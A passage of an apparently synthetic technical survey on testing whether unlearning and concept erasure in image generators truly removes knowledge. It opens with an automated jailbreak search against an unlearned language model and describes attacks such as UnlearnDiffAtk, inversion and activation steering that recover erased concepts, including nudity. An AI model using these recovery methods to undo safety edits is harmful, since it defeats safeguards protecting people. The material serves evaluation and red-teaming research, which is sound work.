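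Disrupting the hidden states may still be harder to get around than a refusal. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on Yi-34B, using one hazardous question each from biology and cybersecurity. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are a very small sample, and the search changed only the prompt. Someone who can change the model's internals could undo the disruption.

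### What the edit itself reveals

A company that erases concepts from an image generator may not want to reveal which ones, for example when people have asked for their likenesses to be removed. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the edited weights with the original public weights and could tell how many concepts the edit had targeted, and which ones from a long list of candidates.

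The tests covered twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, with up to 20 concepts erased at a time. The exact set of erased concepts was identified in 94% to 100% of the edited models, depending on the method and the number of concepts. For video generators, the lowest figure was 90%. Comparing pictures made before and after the edit worked much less well. For models edited with ESD, this comparison found a single erased concept 82% of the time, but only 16% of the concepts when there were five.

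These traces differ from a detector inside the edited model. Finding them requires the original weights as well as the edited ones, and an edit that really deleted a concept could leave them too, since it would have to change the weights tied to that concept. The traces are a problem for anyone who wants to keep the list of erased concepts secret, but they can't show whether the model has forgotten those concepts.

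## Using an image generator as its own classifier

Anyone who can run Stable Diffusion's denoiser can use the model as a generative classifier without further training. They try several labels as prompts and see which one makes a given picture most likely. This is the nearest equivalent of a multiple-choice test for an edited image generator, since the model only turns prompts into pictures and can't pick an answer from a list.

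### From likelihoods to labels

Bayes' rule gives the probability that label c is right for picture x:

p(c | x) = p(x | c)·p(c) / Σⱼ p(x | cⱼ)·p(cⱼ)

Here p(x | c) is how likely the model is to generate x from the prompt c, and the sum runs over all candidate labels. If the labels are equally common, the p(c) terms cancel and the best label is the one with the highest p(x | c).

Diffusion models can't easily calculate p(x | c), but their training provides a substitute. The denoiser learns by reducing the error in its noise predictions. The negative of the average error approximates, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x | c) called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A label that gives a lower error therefore probably fits the picture better.

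Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to build Diffusion Classifier, which works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and a random noise pattern ε.
2. Mix the noise into the picture: x_t = √a_t·x + √(1 − a_t)·ε, where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises.
3. Run the denoiser on x_t once for each label, and record the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise ε.
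4. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average.

Every label has to be tested with the same noise. The error depends much more on the noise pattern than on the label, so with separate noise for each label, even thousands of samples are too few to tell the labels apart reliably. The difference in error between two labels varies much less when both are tested with the same noise.

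Suppose the picture shows a church. The numbers below are invented, and the last row gives the error when the prompt is empty.

| Prompt | t = 250 | t = 500 | t = 750 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | 61 | 40 | 22 | 41 |
| castle | 63 | 45 | 24 | 44 |
| barn | 64 | 47 | 24 | 45 |
| lighthouse | 64 | 48 | 26 | 46 |
| (empty) | 62 | 44 | 23 | 43 |

The classifier chooses "church". Diffusion Classifier computes probabilities by applying the softmax function to the negative of each label's average error, which gives "church" 93% and "castle" 5%. The labels' errors differ most at the middle noise level in this example, as they often do in practice. When Li and colleagues used only one noise level to identify breeds of cats and dogs, accuracy was highest around t = 500. Using noise levels spread evenly over the whole range was even more accurate.

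With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the method identified 87.3% of the pets, 88.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten classes) and 61.4% of those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It identified only 26.4% of aircraft models. So if an edited model fails to recognize a concept, the tester has to check that the original model could recognize it.

### Drawing and recognizing with the same predictions

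Recognition and generation use the same function here. When the program generates a picture, guidance exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. The classifier measures how much that same difference helps on a given picture:

A(x, c) = error with an empty prompt − error with prompt c

I will call this the label's advantage. It approximates log p(x | c) − log p(x), which by Bayes' rule equals log p(c | x) − log p(c). The advantage is positive if the picture makes the label more likely. In the example it is 2 for "church" and −1 for "castle". People who test language models make the same kind of correction when they take an answer's log probability given the question and subtract its log probability without the question.

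An edit may stop "church" from producing churches without stopping the model from recognizing them, because the two tasks use the function on different inputs. Generation starts from pure noise, and the denoiser then receives only the noisy pictures that its own earlier steps have led to. The classifier gives it noisy versions of real churches. If the first few steps of an edited model lead away from churches, it never reaches a nearly finished one, and its predictions for nearly finished churches may be the same as before the edit. The advantage is therefore worth reporting at each noise level as well as on average.

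### What each kind of edit should do

The equations predict a different result for each kind of edit. The table shows these predictions for the invented church picture, assuming each edited model does exactly what it was trained to do, including on noisy versions of real pictures. In the first four rows, the errors for the other labels and the empty prompt stay the same.

| Edit | Error for "church" | Advantage | Probability of "church" |
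|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 2 | 93% |
| "Church" acts like an empty prompt | 43 | 0 | 64% |
| "Church" acts like "barn" | 45 | −2 | 20% |
| ESD | 49 | −6 | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent, if it adds 20 to every error | 61 | 2 | 93% |

If the erased name acts like an empty prompt, the model can no longer recognize churches by that name. Yet "church" still wins in the example, with 64%, because an empty prompt fits every picture moderately well, while "castle", "barn" and "lighthouse" fit a church badly. "Church" would probably win for a teapot too. A tester who looked only at the winning label would wrongly conclude that the model still recognizes churches. Testers can avoid this mistake by looking at the advantage or by including some pictures that match none of the labels.

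Other descriptions of the concept may still work after such an edit. If the edit changes only the model's response to the word "church", then "a stone building with a steeple and stained glass" should keep the same advantage.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present an edit of this kind. Their aim is that no picture from the edited model should contain anything of the erased concept y. They measure this with log p(x | y) − log p(x), the quantity that the advantage approximates, and show that for an ideal denoiser it can be written as an average over noise patterns, added up over noise levels:

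I(x, y) = ½ ∫ E‖prediction without y − prediction with y‖² dα

Reducing the erased name's advantage directly would take too much compute, because training signals would have to pass through two large models. Cheng and colleagues instead train the edited model to generate what the original model would generate without a prompt. They chose this target because it is the closest distribution to the original that doesn't depend on the concept. If the training succeeds, the advantage should fall to zero.

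However, their measure doesn't test that, because it uses the original model to judge pictures that the edited one generated. A low score shows that the edited model no longer produces the concept, but not how it would respond to a photograph of a church.

### Mapping the name to a substitute

Many edits make the model treat the erased name as another one. If it treats "church" as "barn", both labels should have the same error on every picture. The classifier would then choose "castle" for the church picture, and "church" and "barn" would tie for the lowest error on a picture of a barn.

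*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of this. It removes an art style by training the model to respond to a description of a subject in that style as the original model responds to the same subject in another style. The other style is picked at random during training, with similar styles more likely. A squared-error loss leads a model toward the average of its targets, so the model should come to match the old description to a blend of the other styles.

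A poor choice of substitute can preserve what the edit was supposed to remove. In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a method for removing individual training pictures. It adds noise to the unwanted picture and trains the model to turn the result into similar pictures from the retain set. In *BEND*, Leghettas and Püschel (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion almost all the weight goes to the most similar picture. For 10 of the 48 pictures they tested, this substitute was similar enough to exceed a common threshold for copying. Even if such an edit worked perfectly, the prompt would still fit the unwanted picture well.

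Leghettas and Püschel instead use the average of all the retained pictures for the prompt. At high noise levels, a denoiser that had never memorized the unwanted picture would predict this average, so using it should bring the edited model closer to a reference model.

### Why ESD should reverse the classifier

ESD goes further than making the name uninformative. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* gives the target for the edited denoiser, where f is the original denoiser's prediction and η sets the strength of the edit:

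f_new(x_t, c) = f(x_t) − η·[f(x_t, c) − f(x_t)]

The bracket contains the change that the word "church" used to make to the prediction. ESD trains the model to make the opposite change.

To see what this does to the classifier, note that an ideal denoiser's prediction is proportional to −∇log p, where ∇log p is the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more likely fastest. Replacing the predictions with these gradients gives

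∇log p_new(x | c) = ∇log p(x) − η·[∇log p(x | c) − ∇log p(x)]

By Bayes' rule the bracket equals ∇log p(c | x), because p(c) doesn't depend on the picture. The right-hand side is therefore the gradient of log p(x) − η·log p(c | x), and so

p_new(x | c) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

The paper derives the training target from this formula, which also describes what ideal training would produce. Dividing by p(x) leaves 1/p(c | x)^η, so pictures scored with the concept's name now rank in the opposite order. Suppose η = 1 and the original model gave one picture a 90% probability of being a church and another 1%. After the edit, the first picture's likelihood under "church", divided by its likelihood under an empty prompt, is 90 times lower than the same ratio for the second.

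A model can't reverse a ranking without the information behind it. If the edit leaves the empty prompt alone, anyone with the edited model can rearrange the training target to get the old prediction back:

f(x_t, c) = f_new(x_t) + [f_new(x_t) − f_new(x_t, c)] / η

In theory, then, the edited model still holds the whole original distribution of churches, and running the denoiser twice recovers each of the old predictions. It resembles a language model that scores 5% on four-option questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model still recognizes the right answers. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that Zhang and others published in 2023, uses an edited model's own classifying signal to find prompts that bring back the erased concept.

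### How far the reversal should show up in practice

Diffusion Classifier compares squared errors rather than exact likelihoods, so the reversal won't be perfect. Let A be the label's advantage before the edit, and let D be the average squared difference between the original predictions with and without the label. Expanding the squares gives

new error with the label − error with an empty prompt = η·A + η(1 + η)·D

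The ESD row in the table uses η = 1 and assumes that A and D are both 2. The error for "church" is then 49, which is 6 above the error for an empty prompt.

The term with D is never negative, so the erased name can raise the error even on pictures unrelated to churches. For an ideal original denoiser, A averages D on churches and −D on pictures the model generates without a prompt. With η = 1, the name then raises the error by 3D on churches and by D on the unprompted pictures. But under the likelihood formula, "church" should now fit pictures without churches better than an empty prompt does. The results differ because the formula is exact only for clean pictures. On noisy ones, the combined prediction is generally not the best prediction for the new distribution.

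As a second check, a tester could apply Cheng and colleagues' measure to the edited model itself, calculating the squared difference between its predictions with and without the erased name. If the name acts like an empty prompt, the result is zero. After ideal ESD training it is η²·D, where D is the value before the edit, so with η = 1 the edit leaves it unchanged. The measure has no sign, so it can't show whether the name helps or hurts, but it does show whether the model still responds to the name.

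These predictions depend on assumptions that real training may not meet. ESD trains for only 1,000 steps, each on one partly denoised picture that the model being edited generates from the erased name. As the edit takes hold, these pictures should look less like churches, so the training may barely change the model's predictions for noisy pictures of real churches. On those pictures, the word "church" could keep some of its old advantage.

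Unlearning may also change the model's predictions for an empty prompt. ESD has one version that edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture, and another that edits only the other layers. The paper recommends the second for objects because it removes the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. That version is also more likely to change the predictions for an empty prompt, so the derivation is less well supported for objects such as churches than for artists' styles.

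### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to make larger errors on the pictures it should forget. The network uses most of the same weights for every prompt, so the error on those pictures should rise under every prompt. If it rises equally, the ranking of the labels doesn't change. In the last row of the table, the model still gives "church" 93%, though its error on pictures of churches is now much larger under every prompt. If the training always used the caption "church", the error would probably rise most for that label, and the model might stop choosing it.

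The tester therefore also needs to compare the errors themselves with those on pictures from the retain set. This comparison helps the tester apply Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoidance and removal, since only removal should make churches less likely under every prompt. However, a higher error doesn't quite prove a lower likelihood. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) points out that reducing a lower bound on the likelihood, such as the ELBO, doesn't necessarily reduce the likelihood itself.

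### What researchers have measured

A search found no published figures on how accurately an erased model classifies pictures with its own denoiser, so the predictions above remain untested. The test would take little compute. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds per pet picture on one graphics card, for about 2,000 runs of the denoiser, and four labels with 250 runs each would take about half as long. They also chose between squared and absolute errors separately for each dataset. A tester should make that choice on the original model before looking at the edited one.

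Researchers have measured the likelihood of removed pictures, though mostly in models that take no prompts. The clearest results come from *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025), where a model learned to generate handwritten digits from a dataset in which 1% of the pictures were copies of one picture of a T-shirt. The researchers then tried to make the model unlearn the T-shirt picture. The last column shows that picture's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the picture a lower likelihood.

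| Model | T-shirts among generated pictures | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |
| Trained further on digits only | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| SISS, λ = 0 | 0.003% | 1.04 |
| SISS, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 8.09 |
| Gradient ascent | not given | 15.79 |

SISS combines further training on the retained pictures with gradient ascent on the removed one, here a T-shirt. The setting λ controls how many of the noisy training pictures come from the T-shirt, with none at 0 and half at 0.5. With λ = 0, the model generated about one T-shirt in 30,000 pictures, yet it assigned the T-shirt almost as high a likelihood as before unlearning.

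These two results are compatible. Such figures are usually in bits per pixel, and each digit has 784 pixels. If the model had only become 250 times less likely to start drawing the T-shirt, its score would rise by log₂(250)/784, or about 0.01. By the same calculation, the gap between the original and the retrained model is about 4,000 bits. The SISS model with λ = 0 had become very unlikely to draw the T-shirt but had kept nearly all its information about what the T-shirt looks like. This fits the earlier point about inputs, because that model's training never used noisy versions of the T-shirt.

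As predicted, gradient ascent raised the figure, but it went far above the retrained model's 6.17 and ruined the digits. SISS with λ = 0.5 also exceeded 6.17, but by less and with little damage to the digits. If an edited model assigns a picture a much lower likelihood than a reference model does, the difference may reveal which picture someone wanted to remove.

A T-shirt among digits is an extreme case, since nothing else in the data resembles it. Shi and colleagues removed single pictures from models trained on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. The negative log-likelihood rose from 3.22 to 3.44 with ReTrack and to 4.33 with gradient ascent. They give no figure for a retrained model here. Such a model might well assign the missing picture about the same likelihood as the original model does, because its training data would still include thousands of similar pictures. Successful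 unlearning could then produce only a small rise. The same would apply to churches if the training data still included many castles and town halls.

### Comparing with retrained models

In GUDA, Murata and colleagues wanted to find which class of training pictures contributed most to a generated picture. They trained one model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more that each left out one class. For each of 2,048 generated pictures, they measured how much the ELBO fell when each class was left out, and chose the class with the largest fall. They then tried to get the same answers from unlearned models, which take far less time to make than retrained ones.

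The unlearned models assigned the same class as the retrained models to 72.7% of the pictures with ReTrack's loss and 61.9% with ESD's, where guessing would give 10%. A method with no unlearning, which chose the class whose pictures looked most similar, agreed with the retrained models 66.2% of the time. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that unlearning imitates retraining than the comparison with guessing suggests. In a similar test with 16 art styles in Stable Diffusion, agreement was 45.6% with unlearning and 33.8% with similarity alone.

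The measure also limits the agreement. When Murata and colleagues replaced the ELBO with a direct estimate of the likelihood, the same retrained models gave the same answer for only 68.3% of the pictures. All these percentages compare only which class ranks first. An unlearned model could rank the right class first and still assign its pictures a much higher likelihood than a retrained model does. Murata and colleagues don't report the ELBO values needed to check this.

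*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* instead measures the likelihood of the starting noise from which an edited model can reproduce a picture of an erased concept. It finds this noise for pictures of six erased concepts by working backward through the denoising steps. It then calculates how far the noise's likelihood is from that of ordinary random noise, and divides this distance by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means that pictures of the erased concept are no harder to reach than the photographs. Across nine erasure methods, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many ratios were close to those of the unedited model.

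This shows that the edited models can still generate the erased pictures from fairly ordinary starting noise. It doesn't show how likely the models are to generate them, because that also depends on how much the denoising steps spread out or squeeze together neighboring starting points. Without a reference model, it is also unclear how much the result depends on memory, because a model never trained on pictures of parachutes might be able to reproduce a photograph of one in the same way.

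### Not the usual "classification accuracy"

Papers on concept erasure often report a classification accuracy, which usually measures whether the edited model can still generate the concept rather than whether it can recognize it. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, each edited model generates 200 pictures from a prompt that names the erased class. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, then classifies them, and a lower score means better erasure. In a recognition test, the edited model itself classifies pictures that come from outside, so a model could score 0% on the first test and 90% on the second. Guiding an edited generator with a separately trained classifier is also different from a recognition test, since the knowledge could then come from the classifier.

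Generated pictures can be a poor guide to what the denoiser can tell apart, even when the model hasn't been edited. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the names of pet breeds. It identified the breed of 31.3% of real pets, compared with 87.3% for the denoiser. They suspect that the classifier learned to rely on features of the generated pictures that don't carry over to real photographs.

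## Giving an image generator part of the erased concept

Testers can also give an edited generator part of the erased concept and see whether it produces the rest. The cue may be a text description, half a picture, or starting noise computed from a finished picture. The more the cue contains, the less the model has to add, so if an erased concept such as a church reappears, it may come from the model or from the cue. The tests below don't change the model's weights, whereas *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses light fine-tuning to bring erased concepts back.

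### Avoidance and removal

The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between avoidance and removal concerns which part of the drawing process an edit changes. At each step, a program that uses guidance replaces the denoiser's prediction with

f(x_t) + g·[f(x_t, c) − f(x_t)]

where f(x_t) is the prediction with an empty prompt, f(x_t, c) is the prediction with the prompt, and g is the strength of the guidance. Guidance-based avoidance changes the bracket, so the word "church" no longer leads toward churches. The prediction with an empty prompt can stay as it was, and with it the ability to finish a picture that already looks like a church. Destruction-based removal changes f(x_t), which makes churches unlikely under any prompt. The word may still lead toward churches, but the model ends up drawing something similar that it finds more likely.

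If the model has learned to avoid churches, it should therefore generate them again when given a cue other than the word "church". If its knowledge of churches has been removed, such cues should help much less, but the model is more likely to get worse at generating similar concepts.

Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, gradient ascent and two versions of ESD. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u edits the denoiser more broadly. RECE edits the model repeatedly, each time targeting the prompt vectors that still produce the concept. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then trains the model to resist them. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

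### Finishing a picture that the original model began

In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. The table, based on the preprint by Lu and colleagues, shows how often a separate classifier recognized the erased concept in the finished image. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized unrelated concepts that the edited model was asked to draw.

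| Method | Plain prompt | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With a plain prompt, ESD-x and gradient ascent seem almost equally successful at erasing the concept. When the original model starts the picture, the model treated with ESD-x completes the concept in more than half of cases, and the one treated with gradient ascent in almost none. The original model scored 78% on this test, so the ESD-x model reaches about 70% of the original's score.

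The original model accounts for some of that success, because it could generate churches and it determined the layout. If it ran all 50 steps, every method would score 78%, regardless of what knowledge remained in the edited model. All seven methods score higher when the original model runs 10 steps instead of 5, and STEREO's score rises from 3% to 21%. A result after 5 steps is therefore better evidence about the edited model than one after 10.

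Gradient ascent serves as a rough control. Its model received the same kind of cue and could not use it, so the cue alone is evidently not enough. But a model edited with gradient ascent differs from one that never learned the concept. In the experiment with the T-shirt among handwritten digits, gradient ascent made the removed picture far less likely than retraining did. A model that had never learned churches might therefore finish more of these pictures than the 3% in the table.

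General damage to the models could also explain part of the difference. The methods that resist the cues best also leave models worst at drawing unrelated concepts, as the last column shows, and a model that draws everything badly will finish churches badly. Giving each edited model half-finished pictures of concepts it was supposed to keep would show how much of its failure is specific to the erased concept.

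### Filling a hole

The Task Vector model had resisted the prompt searches, but it still filled in recognizable versions of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given pictures with the middle masked out. Across the study, the classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of the pictures the original model filled in and in 62% to 69% of those the edited models filled in.

Those percentages are a weak measure of the edits, because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the tester supplied. Lu and colleagues report that gradient ascent and STEREO produced little or no meaningful filling, yet they scored 61.7% and 63.8%. The classifier apparently still recognizes a church about 62% of the time when the middle of the picture is a meaningless patch. If so, only the 16 points between 62% and 78% reflect what the model put in the hole, and UCE and ESD-x, both at 69.1%, recovered a little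 under half of them.

A second measure uses CLIP to score how well the filled-in area alone matches the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. This is the better measure, though a model can raise its score by continuing patterns from the edge of the hole. The swirling brushstrokes around a gap in *Starry Night* are strong clues to what belongs inside, even for a model that was not trained on the painting.

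### Adding noise or a classifier's guidance

The noise test gives no picture as a cue. After each denoising step, it adds some random noise back, which lets the process wander further than usual:

next picture = (current picture − predicted noise) + η·(new random noise)

Lu and colleagues tried seven values of η between 1.0 and 1.85, ran the test several times, and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept. The classifier then recognized the concept in 30.7% of the images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE and 2.7% for gradient ascent.

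Choosing the best image could account for much of this. A plain prompt succeeds 4.4% of the time with UCE, so at least one of seven independent tries would succeed 1 − 0.956⁷ = 27% of the time, which is more than the noise test achieved. The same calculation gives 25% for RECE, 23% for ESD-x and 7% for ESD-u. The noise test far exceeded the calculated figure only for ESD-u. These figures are probably too high, since repeated tries with one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, but a fair comparison would still give the plain prompt the same number of tries. In a later study that allowed one try per prompt, the noise test brought back 4% of the erased concepts.

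The final version of the paper adds a test with a trained classifier. As Lu and colleagues describe it, this small network learns to estimate the probability that a half-finished picture contains the erased concept. At each step, the program calculates how to change the picture to raise that probability, and moves it a little in that direction. A third-party summary of the final version by Lu and colleagues gives these rates of recovery:

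| Method | Classifier guidance | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Here the tester supplies knowledge of the concept at every step, through a classifier that has learned what the concept looks like. In Diffusion Classifier, by contrast, the edited model itself does the recognizing. Gradient ascent's low score suggests that the classifier can't produce a picture of a church by itself and needs a model that can turn its guidance into one. The search also covered 24 guidance strengths, so the number of tries matters here as well.

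Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models draw in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often produced one consistent substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. The consistent substitutes fit their account of removal and resemble what Cho and colleagues saw in models that had never learned Van Gogh's style, which drew in a consistent but wrong style. But Lu and colleagues point out that this test can fail, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

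The results support classifying UCE and ESD as avoidance. The case for classifying gradient ascent as removal is weaker, because there is no reference model to show where removal ends and damage begins. STEREO and RECE don't fit either description neatly. Both resisted UnlearnDiffAtk's search for prompts fairly well, with the attack succeeding 3.7% of the time against STEREO and 7.2% against RECE, but both brought back erased concepts when given an unfinished picture.

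### Describing the concept without naming it

A description is a much smaller cue than half a picture. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, using prompts that either name the concept or only describe it. One prompt for "dog" mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased object in the generated pictures, averaged over 79 kinds of object. MACE is a method designed to erase many concepts at once.

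| Model | Prompt with the name | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94% | 77% |
| ESD | 10% | 38% |
| UCE | 17% | 26% |
| MACE | 1% | 30% |

MACE is the most effective of the three when the prompt names the object, but UCE does better when the prompt describes it instead. Given descriptions, the edited models still draw the objects between a third and a half as often as the unedited model does. This is to be expected from edits aimed mainly at a name. In Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors for the denoiser. If an edit leaves that encoder unchanged, a description of a dog can still produce vectors that lead the denoiser to draw one.

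Scores after editing need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. For celebrities, the unedited model drew the right person from a long description only 7.5% of the time, so a low score after editing is almost no evidence that the edit worked. For art styles, it scored 10.9%, compared with 6.9% after MACE. A tester who saw only the second figure might conclude that MACE had removed 93% of the styles, when descriptions rarely produced them even before the edit.

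Some descriptions give the model more of the erased concept than others. The description of dogs leaves out fur, ears and muzzle, so the model has to supply them, and a recognizable dog is good evidence that it retains information about what dogs look like. The description of the Converse logo mentions black canvas high-top shoes with a star in a circle. A model that was never trained on images of the brand but could draw stars, circles and shoes might produce an image close enough for a classifier to identify it as the logo.

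### Searching for noise that contains the picture

Inversion studies give the generator the most of the erased concept, because they work backward from a finished picture of it to starting noise that reproduces the picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* also uses the picture's caption in the search, so the generator is given text as well as noise. For all nine erasure methods, the search found noise that reproduced pictures of the erased concepts with a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range or less (25 decibels or more).

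The paper counts this as memory, but it defines memory as the ability to generate an image or a concept, whether from training on it or from generalization. A model that was never trained on images of churches could therefore count as having a memory of churches if it could generate one.

The starting noise has room for the whole picture. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture into 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the starting noise consists of the same number of values. A denoiser that has learned nothing shows how far this can go. Suppose it always predicts zero noise. Working backward, each step then only makes the compressed picture z₀ fainter, and the search ends at

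starting noise = √a_T · z₀

where a_T is close to zero. Drawing forward from there reverses the same steps and returns z₀ exactly. This useless denoiser would reproduce every picture perfectly, because the "noise" is a faint copy of the picture.

The likelihood ratio in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* might not detect this. With the useless denoiser, the noise for pictures of the erased concept and for everyday photographs would be equally far from ordinary noise, so the ratio would be close to 1, which counts as remembering the concept.

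The published examples don't look like faint copies, but their starting noise isn't quite ordinary. For nudity erased with EraseDiff, the paper reports an average negative log-likelihood of 24,400 for the noise it found and 23,300 for true random noise, with a standard deviation of 91. That puts the noise it found 12 standard deviations from typical. The noise for everyday photographs was 18 standard deviations away, so the erased pictures are no harder to reach than other photographs. A program that draws its starting noise at random would practically never hit on noise like this for either kind of picture.

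Reconstruction quality seems to depend more on the picture than on the model's memory. It was lower for churches and Van Goghs than for parachutes, which the paper attributes to bricks and brushstrokes being harder to reproduce than smooth surfaces. The paper also found many starting points that lead to the same erased picture, with an average quality of 24.7 decibels in one example, and suggests that full erasure may therefore be infeasible. Part of this variety comes from searching for different compressed versions that decode to the same picture. Erasure methods for the denoiser don't change the decoder, so that part of the variety may show little about what they removed.

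### What a random network can reproduce

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the control needed to check this argument. They tried to make an untrained denoiser with random weights reproduce pictures in Van Gogh's style and pictures of Taylor Swift, then scored the results with a style classifier and a celebrity detector. TINA is the earlier version of their test.

| Search method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
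|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The first three methods would have detected knowledge of Taylor Swift even in a network that had never been trained on pictures of people. This casts doubt on any inversion study that doesn't use such a network as a control.

TINA+ works with an empty prompt. It adds noise to the compressed picture to skip the first tenth of the way, then goes through the remaining steps, adjusting the picture at each one until it agrees with the edited model's own prediction. It also watches the picture's energy, the sum of its squared values. When noise is added in the normal way, the expected energy at step t is

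a_t·‖z₀‖² + (1 − a_t)·D

where D is 16,384, the number of values. A faint copy has far too little energy, because the picture shrinks and no noise takes its place. TINA+ penalizes the search when the energy falls more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value, and this penalty accounts for the drop to 0% in the last row.

Even with this restriction, TINA+ usually recovered the erased concept. Across eight erasure methods for each concept, it succeeded with 89.5% of the pictures of churches, 75.0% of those of tench (a kind of fish) and 66.8% of those in Van Gogh's style. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded with 49.8%, 32.3% and 46.9%. After STEREO had erased churches, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered 10% and TINA+ 78%. On PixArt, a generator with a different design, TINA+ recovered 42 of 50 parachutes after ESD had stopped the plain prompt from producing any. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that erased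 concepts reappear more than 90% of the time when the tester can use the model's internals, either to work back to the starting noise or to learn a new prompt vector.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure mostly cuts the link between text and image and leaves the visual knowledge in place. Their control rules out the possibility that the search can produce a picture from a network with no visual knowledge, but not that it can do so from a network trained on other pictures. Such a network can generate edges, skin, stone and sky, and combine them in ways that were absent from its training data. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, including photographs of faces the generator was never trained on.

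The celebrity results are the hardest to interpret because TINA+ might work equally well on a stranger's face. It recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases after STEREO. If it did as well with a stranger, the result would show that the model can still draw faces in general, not that it retains information about Swift's.

The scores also vary little between erasure methods. For churches they range from 78% to 94%, while UnlearnDiffAtk's range from 4% to 98%. Perhaps all eight methods leave the same visual knowledge behind, or perhaps the test mostly measures a general ability to reproduce pictures, which none of the methods was meant to remove. STEREO's results fit the second explanation, since it has the lowest score for churches and Van Gogh and was also among the methods that did the most damage to unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues' tests.

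Another observation is weak evidence that the edited models still remembered the erased objects. The starting noise for four erased objects showed little grouping by object, so it was not an obvious copy of the picture, but the hidden states it produced in the edited models formed clear groups. However, a model that had never learned about churches or parachutes might also respond differently to noise that leads to such different pictures.

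### Putting a direction back into the model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, supply a cue inside the network. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, the tools that split hidden states into features, and requires both the original and the edited model. For a cat, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the animal, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. Keep the cases where the original model draws a cat and the edited one doesn't.
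2. Find the three parts of the original network that respond most clearly to the difference, and train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's hidden states in each.
3. In each part, choose ten features whose response to "cat" was strong before the edit and weak after it.
4. Combine the original model's values for these features into one fixed direction per part. Add it to the edited model's hidden states at every step and every position in the picture.
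5. Test on scenes that played no role in choosing the direction, and compare with a control that assigns the same values to randomly chosen features.

The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough suitable cases. The table shows, for three of the methods, how often a detector found the concept after the intervention. The rate for the random controls in these combinations never exceeded 8%, and it was 0% for cats after UCE.

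| Concept | ESD-x | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 76% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 92% | 18% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 15% | 0% |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 94% | 78% | 55% |

Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the intervention beats the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. By this rule, they recovered 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 5 of 19 involving styles. All five involved Seurat's style, and for two of them the detector's result depended on whether "pointillism" was available as an alternative label.

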